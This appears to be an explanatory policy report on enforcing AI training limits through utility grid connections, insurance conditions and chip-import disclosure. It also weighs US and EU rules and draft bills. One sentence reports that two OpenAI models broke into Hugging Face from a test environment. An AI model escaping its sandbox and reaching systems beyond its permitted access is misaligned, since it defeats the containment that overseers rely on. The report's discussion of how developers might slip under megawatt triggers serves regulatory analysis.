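# Grid-connection permits, insurance requirements and chip-import disclosure as ways to enforce limits on AI training

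## What a large training run needs and what the three levers would do

Grid-connection permits, insurance requirements and chip-import disclosure are three administrative tools a government could use to enforce limits on training large AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of specialized chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a town. A developer therefore has to deal with a utility, usually an insurer, and, if the chips come from abroad, a customs office. All three already keep records and can turn applicants away. Under the proposal, they would also have to ask whether the developer has permission to train. No government has adopted the whole scheme. Some parts build on existing rules and others on bills, but much of it is still only an idea.

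An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, the software works out how each parameter should change to improve them, every machine applies the changes, and the cycle repeats for weeks or months. Developers prefer to keep all the machines in one building because of this constant exchange between them, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

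The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. One operation on two numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a large run reaches 10^25 or 10^26 of them. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The chips descend from graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Each server holds eight chips, and a data center holds thousands of servers, along with the network that connects them and the cooling equipment that removes their heat.

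*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can use this hardware to regulate AI. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can't be recalled once released, but compute is physical. A large cluster is detectable because it fills a big building and draws a lot of power (the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023). Whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, and an inspector can count them. Very few firms make them, and TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The paper also explains why a regulator would want to act before a model exists. A finished model runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, and copies spread, so a rule that applies only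 to use has to be enforced against many small operations.

Under the paper's notion of excludability, whoever possesses a chip can shut others out by, in the paper's crude phrase, unplugging it. That doesn't help when the chip's owner is also the one breaking the rule, and the three levers are meant to fill this gap. The paper's own enforcement ideas are mostly technical, such as limits on how many chips can link together, or hardware that a regulator could disable remotely. Utilities, insurers and customs offices would instead enforce the limits from outside, using powers they partly have.

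### From FLOP to megawatts

A law that sets its limit in FLOP means nothing to a utility, which deals in megawatts. Two formulas connect them:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

site power = chips × power per chip, including cooling

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves over the run. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break. The example below assumes 40 percent.

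A training run of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100 chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that peak, it performs about 396 trillion operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.78 million seconds).

Parshall estimates the power needed from the 10.2-kilowatt rating of an eight-chip H100 server. In practice, jobs draw about 80 percent of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, and he adds 60 percent for cooling, which brings each chip to about 1.6 kilowatts. The site then needs about 53 megawatts, the average use of some 44,000 American homes. About 1,800 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips could do the same job on 33 megawatts, because each eight-chip server does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts on the same assumptions.

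If the developer can wait a year, 8,000 H100s and 13 megawatts are enough. The electricity bill hardly changes, since the run uses about 115 gigawatt-hours either way. Everything scales in proportion to the FLOP:

| Size of run | H100s, 90 days | Site power, H100 | Site power, B200 | H100s, one year | Site power, H100, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 5.3 MW | 3.3 MW | 800 | 1.3 MW |
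| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 53 MW | 33 MW | 8,000 | 13 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 530 MW | 330 MW | 80,000 | 130 MW |

These estimates are rough. At 30 percent utilization, the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 43,000 H100s and 71 megawatts; at 50 percent, it takes 26,000 H100s and 42 megawatts. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30 to 110 percent to the power needed. A large purpose-built center is probably near the bottom of that range, which would reduce the 53 megawatts to 43. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train at 8 bits needs about half as many chips for the same number of operations. Parshall describes a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP on about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. He calls his assumptions generous, and the figures imply a utilization near 80 percent. At 40 percent, the same run needs twice as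 many chips and twice as much power.

A legal threshold applies to the total number of operations, while a grid connection limits only how fast a site can perform them. Site size is therefore an imperfect proxy for the size of a run, because a developer can do the same run at a smaller site by taking longer. Special rules for large loads often start somewhere between 20 and 75 megawatts, so they would probably cover the 90-day run but not the one-year run, which needs only 13 megawatts.

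Some proposals also limit the speed of the whole cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^20 FLOP/s as a commonly cited figure. That is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s, which would draw about 165 megawatts and could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The limit would have to be less than a tenth of 10^20 FLOP/s to catch a developer who spreads the same run over a year.

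### What the law requires now

The lowest relevant threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, that period can start as soon as it becomes known that the model will pass the threshold, which may be well before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page. Providers of such models have to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP, a much lower amount of training compute that four H100 servers could reach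 in about 90 days.

These duties have carried penalties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also demand documents and order corrections. But it has no independent way of learning that a run is under way. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU found out from a company blog post.

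California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

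Neither law requires a developer to get official permission before training. A training license would require it for any run above the threshold, and an unlicensed run would be unlawful from the first day, whatever the model's capabilities. Some proposals include licensing, such as the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would combine it with chip tracking and limits built into the hardware. The EU, California and the US federal government have no such license. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require filings for services offered to the public, so the requirement is tied to release.

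The federal government has moved the other way. A June 2026 executive order lets it vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that participation is voluntary for developers. A White House legislative framework, which Congress has not enacted, would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

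The main federal instrument is a set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee read the results. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

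Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same day. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both rent out data centers on an enormous scale, so an accord without them does little to settle who may use the machines.

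The three levers depend on a license, which does not yet exist. Without one, a utility or an insurer would have no document to ask for.

### The three levers

**Grid connection.** Before a data center can draw tens of megawatts, the utility studies how the new load would affect the network, the two sides sign a contract, and crews often have to build lines or a substation. A license condition would also require the customer to show either a training license or a signed declaration that the site will host no run above the threshold. The customer would have to do this before energization, when the power is turned on. A false declaration would give the utility grounds to disconnect the site and give prosecutors a possible basis for charges.

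**Insurance.** Lenders who finance a data center generally want the building and equipment insured. A legislature could use insurance in two ways. It could make liability insurance a condition of the training license, so that an underwriter with money at stake examines the developer's precautions. Or it could forbid insurers to cover a site that hosts an unlicensed run, which would put the owner in breach of a loan that requires coverage. The ban would penalize unlicensed training only where a lender or someone else insists that the site be insured.

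**Chip-import disclosure.** The importer of record, the party legally answerable for a customs declaration, already states what the goods are, what they are worth and where they come from. A disclosure rule would add the model and number of AI chips, the final buyer and the address where the chips will run. These entries would feed a chip registry. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international version of such a registry. By the conversion above, 8,000 H100-equivalents at one address are enough to train a 10^26 model within a year, so an official who saw that many registered there could ask whether their owner has a license. Officials could also find a developer who trains slowly on 13 megawatts, too little to draw special attention from the utility, provided that the chips were declared at customs.

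### When gatekeepers work

Governments often make private parties help enforce the law. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare advance controls on compute to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying workers. The standard theory of such arrangements comes from *Gatekeepers* (1986), in which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Examples of such people are accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire workers without papers.

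He set four conditions. The misconduct must be serious, and feasible penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. The gatekeeper must have little or no private incentive to stop it. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers it could use. And legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

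Whether fines alone would deter an unlicensed run depends on the value of the resulting model, which for a leading developer could be far more than 3 percent of turnover. The gatekeepers' private incentives to enforce limits are too weak. A utility earns money by selling power, a property insurer covers fire damage but has no stake in the harm a model later does to others, and a customs broker, who files declarations for an importer, earns a fee for getting goods through. The difficulties are reliability and detection, and they differ from one gatekeeper to the next.

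Utilities do best on reliability, because in most places a single company owns the wires, and a developer who dislikes its terms has to move the project or generate power on site. Detection is harder. A monthly bill shows how much electricity a building used, but a data center that answers users' questions all day can use as much as one that trains models. The least expensive solution is for the utility to check a document and leave it to somebody else to find out whether the document is true, but this lets through any developer willing to lie on the form. Cutting off power is also blunt, a problem that *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) associates with interventions far upstream of the harm. It stops the training run and everything else in the data center, including the work of customers who have done nothing wrong, so a utility or a court may well hesitate to do it.

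A developer can get around an insurer's refusal more easily than a utility's. It can try another insurer, go abroad, set up a captive insurer or, if it has no lender to satisfy, go without insurance. Gilson (1990) ran into the same problem when considering whether lawyers could serve as gatekeepers against lawsuits brought for strategic advantage. He asked whether lawyers could spot such suits, whether they would want the role and whether clients would allow it. A client with plenty of other firms to choose from has little reason to allow it. Insurers are better placed than utilities to detect violations, though, because an underwriter can ask questions, send an engineer to the site and refuse to pay if the answers were false. That gives the insurer a reason to look, if the law ties the policy to the license.

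Customs brokers would make poor gatekeepers on their own. They mostly know what the importer tells them, and an importer can change brokers or file its own declaration. The lever is plausible because the customs agency can open crates and hold shipments that don't match their papers. A broker who files an extra line of data is closer to a whistleblower, whom Kraakman treats separately from the gatekeeper, because the broker isn't withholding anything from the importer. The data helps only if an official checks it against a list of licenses, and by then the chips may already be installed.

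## How a data center gets a grid connection and where a license condition would attach

A developer usually contacts the utility before the other two gatekeepers, long before any chips arrive. The utility and the public authorities involved can reject a connection request over money, land or the capacity of the wires, but no rule makes approval depend on permission to train a model.

### From load request to live power

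Most US states give one utility a monopoly over a territory. In return, a state utility commission supervises what the utility builds, what it charges and its terms of service. According to Wiseman and McHale's *Governing the Energy Bottleneck*, a data center in such a state sends its connection request to that utility. In states with competitive electricity markets, it may be able to apply directly to a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network across several utilities' territories. PJM, the largest of these operators, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates grid operators, so a data center can have both a state and a federal regulator.

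The connection request states where the site is, how much power it will draw at its peak and when. On June 18, 2026, FERC told PJM to justify or revise its rules for handling such requests. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what FERC thought the rules lacked. Applicants would have to supply data on the load's characteristics and disclose any "substantially similar" request pending for the same customer.

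A license condition could add a few entries to the form: the company that will use the computers, its ultimate owner, the number and model of the chips, and whether anyone plans a training run above the compute threshold. The utility could then roughly check the chip count against the power requested. If an applicant asks for 50 megawatts but lists 5,000 H100s, which need about 8 megawatts, the utility can ask what the rest is for.

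At this stage the applicant can only make a declaration, because a training license would cover a particular run and a developer who expects power in 2029 probably hasn't designed that run yet. If the utility required the license itself, the licensing agency would have to approve runs before developers had planned them.

The applicant next pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land, by deed, lease or option. FERC proposed a non-refundable application fee, followed by requirements that become stricter as the studies proceed, such as milestones or larger financial commitments. The fee and requirements are meant to discourage requests for projects that applicants may never build. A legislature could also make an applicant forfeit its deposit and its place in the queue for a false declaration, and losing the place would probably hurt the applicant more.

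Engineers then model the new load's effect on the network to find which lines would overload and what would have to be built. FERC wants this done in 60 to 90 days. During that time, the licensing agency could investigate the declaration, checking who owns the applicant and whether the named user has a license or has applied for one.

Most of the license terms belong in the connection agreement, which the utility and the customer sign. The state commission generally approves the standard terms. FERC wants an additional three-party contract among the grid operator PJM, the transmission line owner and the data center customer, under which the customer pays for network upgrades even if it never uses them. The data center's owner would sign that contract itself, whereas in much of the federal process the utility or power supplier applies for transmission service on the owner's behalf.

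The agreement could forbid any unlicensed training run at the site and require the owner to put the same prohibition in every lease. It could also require the owner to give notice before selling the site or taking a new tenant, and to admit inspectors from the licensing agency. It could let the utility disconnect the site once the agency certifies a violation, so the utility would not have to decide for itself whether a customer had trained a model illegally.

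Developers would fight over such terms, as they already do over less demanding ones. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) describes two disputes before FERC. Microsoft objected to agreements for its planned data centers in Wisconsin. PowerHouse Hillwood, a developer, accused the Chicago utility ComEd of using its monopoly to kill a project in Illinois.

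Construction is often the longest stage. A new substation or transmission line commonly takes years, and state and local authorities decide where the buildings and lines may go. They could ask for the declaration again with the building permit, but a building without chips can't train anything, so there is little to inspect. The project itself can change during construction. The Energy Department told FERC in October that it wants a way to "continuously track" whether a project enters service, shrinks or is canceled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The aim is to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the same record could show that a site approved for one company now belongs to another.

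Energization is the best moment to demand the license. By then the developer knows which chips it has and what it plans to do with them, and the utility can refuse power without shutting down an operation that is already running. Large sites are usually energized in blocks, so a utility could ask for the certificate before each one, which would give the agency several chances to review a 200-megawatt campus.

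After that, the condition has to keep applying when tenants change and licenses expire. The owner could renew its declaration every year, alongside whatever reporting the law requires after connection. Disconnection would need a procedure, which could borrow from existing state rules on how much notice a utility must give before cutting off a customer for not paying. The hardware for disconnection may also be available. FERC asked PJM why its rules don't provide for equipment, paid for by the transmission customer, that would let the operator disconnect large loads when reliability requires it.

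FERC also raised the possibility of controls that cap a site's power draw at a set level, which would be a milder penalty than a blackout. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a site full of H100s capped at 5 megawatts would need about two years and seven months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Innocent tenants would still lose some power under a cap, unless the site meters each of them separately.

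### Which runs the megawatt triggers catch

Utilities reserve the special procedure for large customers, but the size threshold varies. The Energy Department's October 2025 proposal to FERC started at 20 megawatts, according to Clean Power Press (2026). Wiseman and McHale cite a database of special tariffs for large customers and crypto miners in which the median threshold was 25 megawatts in September 2025 and the highest was 500 megawatts. FERC (2026) suggested 50 megawatts in its order to PJM, and PJM now uses that figure. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, sets the threshold at 75 megawatts. Georgia lets utilities charge higher rates starting at 100 megawatts.

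The table compares these triggers with three ways of doing a 10^26 FLOP run. The last column gives the shortest time a developer could take to finish that run at a site just below the trigger.

| Trigger | Where it appears | 90 days on H100s (53 MW) | 90 days on B200s (33 MW) | One year on H100s (13 MW) | Shortest run below the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | Energy Department proposal; Sanders bill | caught | caught | missed | 240 days (H100), 150 days (B200) |
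| 25 MW | Median large-load tariff | caught | caught | missed | 190 days, 120 days |
| 50 MW | FERC's suggestion; PJM | caught | missed | missed | 95 days, 60 days |
| 75 MW | Texas | missed | missed | missed | 64 days, 40 days |
| 100 MW | Georgia's rate rule | missed | missed | missed | 48 days, 30 days |

The 90-day H100 run needs an estimated 53 megawatts, which is above a 50-megawatt trigger by much less than the uncertainty of the estimate. With efficient cooling, the same run needs 43 megawatts and falls below the trigger. A developer could complete a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s in about two months without reaching the Texas trigger. None of these triggers would apply to a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which takes only 5.3 megawatts for 90 days. All of them would apply to a 10^27 FLOP run that has to finish in less than about 300 days. With more time, a developer using B200s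 could do that run at a site just below Georgia's 100-megawatt trigger.

One existing rule has a lower threshold. Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, proposed to count a customer as a "high impact large load" from 10 megawatts if it connects at 69 kilovolts or less, and from 50 megawatts at higher voltages. A 13-megawatt site would probably connect at the lower voltage, so the category would include the one-year run. The same run on B200s would draw about 8 megawatts, which is below both thresholds.

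FERC's suggested definition covers a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts, with a peak of 50 megawatts or more. It excludes data centers that share a site with a power plant under a separate arrangement. Several connections to one site count together, so an owner can't avoid the threshold by splitting 60 megawatts between two connections. It could still use two 30-megawatt sites if it can train across the distance between them. Covering only new customers leaves a bigger gap, because the owner of a 200-megawatt data center that is already connected can switch from serving users to training, or rent the whole building to somebody who will train there, without filing a request.

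A megawatt figure cannot distinguish training from serving users, which can take just as much power. The number in a connection request is only a ceiling on what a site may draw, and an operator can switch between the two uses by changing the software. Any trigger low enough to catch slow training also covers many data centers that never train, along with factories and crypto mines. A trigger of 5 or 10 megawatts would be tolerable only if the license condition required those customers just to sign a short form, without waiting for an answer.

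### Who has the authority to impose it

State commissions have the most direct power, since a data center is normally a retail customer and states set the terms of retail service. That power is constrained because a utility must serve every paying customer in its territory and may not treat classes of customers differently without justification.

Utilities have tested the second constraint on cryptocurrency miners. A public utility district in Grant County, Washington, put them into a separate class with its own rate. Wiseman and McHale cite a 2019 federal decision in which the court noted that the district had justified every element of that rate by the direct and indirect costs of serving the miners. In 2024, FERC rejected special wholesale rates that Basin Electric, a power cooperative, had proposed for large loads. Wiseman and McHale write that arguments for such rates fail at the federal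 level because the evidence of higher costs is inadequate.

By this standard, an AI-safety condition would be hard to justify. An unlicensed training run uses as much power as a licensed run of the same size, over the same wires, and costs the utility no more to supply. A commission could justify requiring a larger deposit from data centers or limiting sudden jumps in their demand, but neither measure has anything to do with a training license. If a commission required the license on its own authority, a developer who sued would have a good case that the commission was using its powers over rates and reliability for a different purpose.

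FERC is in an even weaker position. In its October 2025 proposal, the Energy Department argued that connecting large loads directly to the interstate grid is part of transmission service, which FERC regulates. According to White & Case, state regulators objected, and FERC chose to limit its June 18 orders to the six grid operators under its jurisdiction. ENR noted that the five commissioners voted unanimously and that the orders do not cover Texas, which operates a grid outside federal jurisdiction.

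FERC claimed exclusive authority over the interstate transmission service that large loads need, including the studies, and left the terms of retail sales to the states. The states also decide who may sell electricity within their borders and where a data center may be built, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). FERC's orders demand explanations but "do not change any tariff", according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The 60-to-90-day studies and the new disclosures therefore remain FERC's preferences until it accepts tariffs that contain them.

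PJM's experience shows how narrow the federal power is in practice. Its independent market monitor, a watchdog for the regional electricity market, filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM may refuse transmission service to large loads it can't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on March 23 because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break any law or rule without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The decision doesn't forbid every refusal, but if a grid operator can't get a clear right to refuse a customer when it's short of electricity, it's hard to see how it would get one to refuse a customer that has no AI license.

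PJM then tried to decide who would lose power in a shortage. Doubts about its authority had already led it to replace mandatory load reduction in an early version with a registry of large loads, as it explained in June (PJM, 2026). The plan it filed in August brought curtailment back. According to the American Public Power Association, when supplies ran short, PJM would have ordered each zone to cut demand in proportion to its new large loads that had no new generation to match. The states could have used the registry to identify the customers with those loads.

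FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on October 9, saying the curtailment scheme intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, quotes the objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". A license condition in PJM's tariff would do much the same thing, for a reason less related to PJM's job.

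FERC accepted the 50-megawatt definition and the registry, effective October 12. The registry could also support a licensing scheme. PJM wrote that the registry's data would help states judge whether technology companies are keeping a pledge to bring or pay for new generation, so it expects officials to use grid records to check promises made elsewhere. A legislature could require PJM to record in the registry whether each site has filed a training declaration, and the licensing agency would act on that information.

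The grid operators answered the June orders on November 16, after FERC had offered them up to 90 extra days. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on loads that can cut their demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and making costs public. PJM's review would take much longer than FERC's 60 to 90 days, though it would cover more. An agency could check declarations during that year without further delaying the developer.

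Texas doesn't have the federal problem. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections while the state audited a queue of requests for 474 gigawatts, enough for almost 9,000 53-megawatt sites. According to *Why is AI data center growth colliding with the US power grid?*, a blog post by the recruitment firm Spencer Ogden, the order covers every AI data center request in the state and denies grid access to projects that fail to comply. The procedure is close to what a licensing scheme would need, because the state demands documents and withholds power from those who can't produce them. But the documents concern whether projects are genuine and how they would affect the grid.

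On September 18 the Texas utility commission adopted new rules for large connections that were softer than its March draft. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to reach energization milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A state that drops a fee meant to protect its own grid is unlikely to choose to be the only one that refuses power over AI licenses, especially when data center companies can build in another state.

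So the condition needs a new statute. Once a law makes unlicensed training a crime, the argument that the condition discriminates among customers becomes much weaker, because licensed and unlicensed customers are no longer in the same legal position. A state legislature could write the requirement into the terms of retail service, but the White House framework for preempting state AI laws might override it if Congress enacted the framework.

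Congress could go further, because the division of powers between FERC and the states comes from the Federal Power Act, which Congress can amend. It can't order state officials to administer a federal program, a limit the Supreme Court applied in *Printz v. United States* (1997), so it would have to put the duty on utilities or on a federal agency. A simple law would forbid utilities to energize any site above a stated size until the licensing agency has issued a certificate for it. Utilities owned by states, cities and counties would complicate this, since an order to them may look like an order to state officials.

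### The nearest draft: the Sanders bill

The closest thing to such a statute is Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill that Congress has not passed. It would halt construction of new AI data centers and upgrades of existing ones nationwide, unlike the state moratoria of recent years, which apply only locally.

Its definition of an AI data center suits the purpose better than a megawatt figure alone. It covers everything on one site or on adjoining sites under common control, even if several tenants share the buildings. A site qualifies if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", or if it is rated above 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for individual components or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack are rated at 20.4 kilowatts together, so an ordinary training cluster could easily meet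 the rack test.

An inspector can apply the hardware test without knowing what the computers do, but the test would also catch a liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting. The 13-megawatt run would fall under the bill only if it counts as AI development "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define and a developer's lawyers would dispute.

The moratorium would last until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end it. One condition is that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure they are safe and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The others concern jobs, the distribution of wealth, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labor. So a company that met every safety requirement would still have to wait for legislation on matters outside its control.

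The bill links permission to build to AI approval for the industry as a whole. No individual data center would have to show that its user had an approval, during the moratorium or after it. The approval comes before a product's release, so a developer could train a model in an existing building and keep it for internal use without approval. To turn the bill into a license condition, a drafter would have to require approval at the start of training and a certificate for each site.

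The reporting provisions are closer to what a licensing agency needs. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its energy use, "all financial vehicles" involved in operating it, its land agreements, and its agreements with utilities and government bodies. To obtain and verify this information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance.

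The bill's power over permits is its closest equivalent to enforcing limits through grid connections. A company that concealed the owners of one data center could be blocked from building the next. But the bill doesn't identify the permits. The Energy Department doesn't approve ordinary data center connections, which depend on utilities, grid operators and local building departments, and the bill doesn't require any of them to wait to hear from the Secretary. It also sets no fine for building in violation of the moratorium. Finished sites could continue training, though replacing their racks with newer ones might count as an upgrade.

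### Applicants who hide the end user

All of this depends on the utility knowing who will use the power, which it often doesn't. A developer that wants to keep its plans from competitors and land sellers can file through a company created for one project, under a name that doesn't identify the developer. The utility may learn who the real customer is under a confidentiality agreement, and the public may find out much later. Wiseman and McHale note that confidentiality agreements covered some of Meta's dealings with the utility Entergy over a $10 billion data center in Louisiana. Most of this secrecy is ordinary business practice, so a developer with something worse to hide could use the same methods without drawing suspicion.

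The utility's customer may also be a landlord that leases halls to a cloud company, which then rents chips to an AI developer, perhaps for three months. When the landlord requests the connection, nobody in this chain can name the developer, because it isn't a customer yet. A condition that names only the first user is out of date as soon as another user takes over the lease. The condition would have to require each party in the chain to obtain a declaration from the one it rents to.

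FERC's proposed disclosure of duplicate requests would help only in part, because it covers similar requests for the same customer, and an applicant with five project companies can present itself as five customers. The Sanders bill's test of common control would work better if the applicant had to name everyone who controls it, not just the company that signs the form. To protect commercial secrecy, the names can go to the licensing agency under seal, and the utility can receive a certificate that omits them.

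Many requests are duplicates because a developer that needs one site may ask several utilities for power and take the best offer. Georgia Power raised its forecast of demand growth through 2030 from about 400 megawatts in January 2022 to about 6,600 in 2023. Microsoft, a large buyer of power, objected that the forecast counted projects that were considering Georgia but hadn't chosen it. Queued requests at ten utilities in the western United States totaled 44,650 megawatts, nearly as much as those utilities supply at their combined peak.

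PJM may procure as little as 630 megawatts of additional capacity, down from the 6,800 it had planned, after utilities in its region lowered their large-load forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Delay or better forecasting could explain some of the cut, but its size suggests that many of the projects in the earlier forecasts were never firm.

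A licensing agency should record the declarations as they come in, run an automatic check for common owners, and investigate only the projects that have signed an agreement and ordered their transformers. If it investigated every request on the day it arrived, it would spend most of its time on data centers that nobody is going to build.

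## What electricity records reveal about AI training

A declaration on a connection form is useful only if somebody can check it later. The obvious check is the site's electricity use, which the utility already measures for billing. Billing records can show that a site used too little power for a given training run, or that a business uses far more than similar businesses do, but they can't distinguish training from other computing. Doing so requires a meter that takes readings much more often, and so far researchers have tested the idea mostly on simulated data.

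### Records that exist or are planned

About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall. A licensing agency could use a year of these readings to estimate the most computation a site might have done. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 115 gigawatt-hours on H100 chips, or 71 on B200s, under the assumptions of the earlier example. A data center that used 40 gigawatt-hours in a year almost certainly didn't complete such a run on either chip, but one that used 200 could have.

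The utility holds a data center's electricity readings, and an agency enforcing limits on AI training would need legal authority to get them. Without that authority, the agency would depend on what data centers report to governments.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database every year. They report the site's floor area, its total energy use and the energy used by the computing equipment, among other things. The rule covers fairly small sites, since 500 kilowatts is enough for about 500 H100s, which would need about 19 months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold. But the energy figures are annual totals, the public sees only aggregates, and the form has no question about training.

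The United States has no such duty yet. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). In March, the agency had launched voluntary pilots, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). EIA administrator Tristan Abbey called the pilots a step toward "a nationwide mandatory survey" and planned a second round in at least three more states. The November notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer.

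Even a mandatory survey would be of little direct use for enforcement. EIA intends to publish only totals, under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts survey answers to statistical purposes. An official who passed one company's answers to a licensing agency could face prosecution. The totals could still help the licensing agency judge how complete its own records are. If EIA counted 300 sites above a given size and the licensing agency knew of 220, it would know it had missed 80.

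Grid reliability rules could produce a list of data center owners. In July FERC set a timetable for addressing the risks data centers pose to the grid, as Marshall and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards under FERC's supervision and enforces them against the companies on its register, which has consisted mainly of utilities, grid operators and power plant owners. NERC has submitted standards for computing loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If FERC approves them, data center owners would probably have to join the register, and a licensing agency could learn who they are without asking the utility.

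### The Warner bill

A more useful draft for a licensing agency is Senator Mark Warner's S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced in July. It would apply to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, except those the federal government owns and runs for itself. Each year, operators would report their monthly electricity use in megawatt-hours, their peak demand in megawatts, any power they generate on site, and their long-term power contracts. New data centers would file estimates 180 days before opening. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports.

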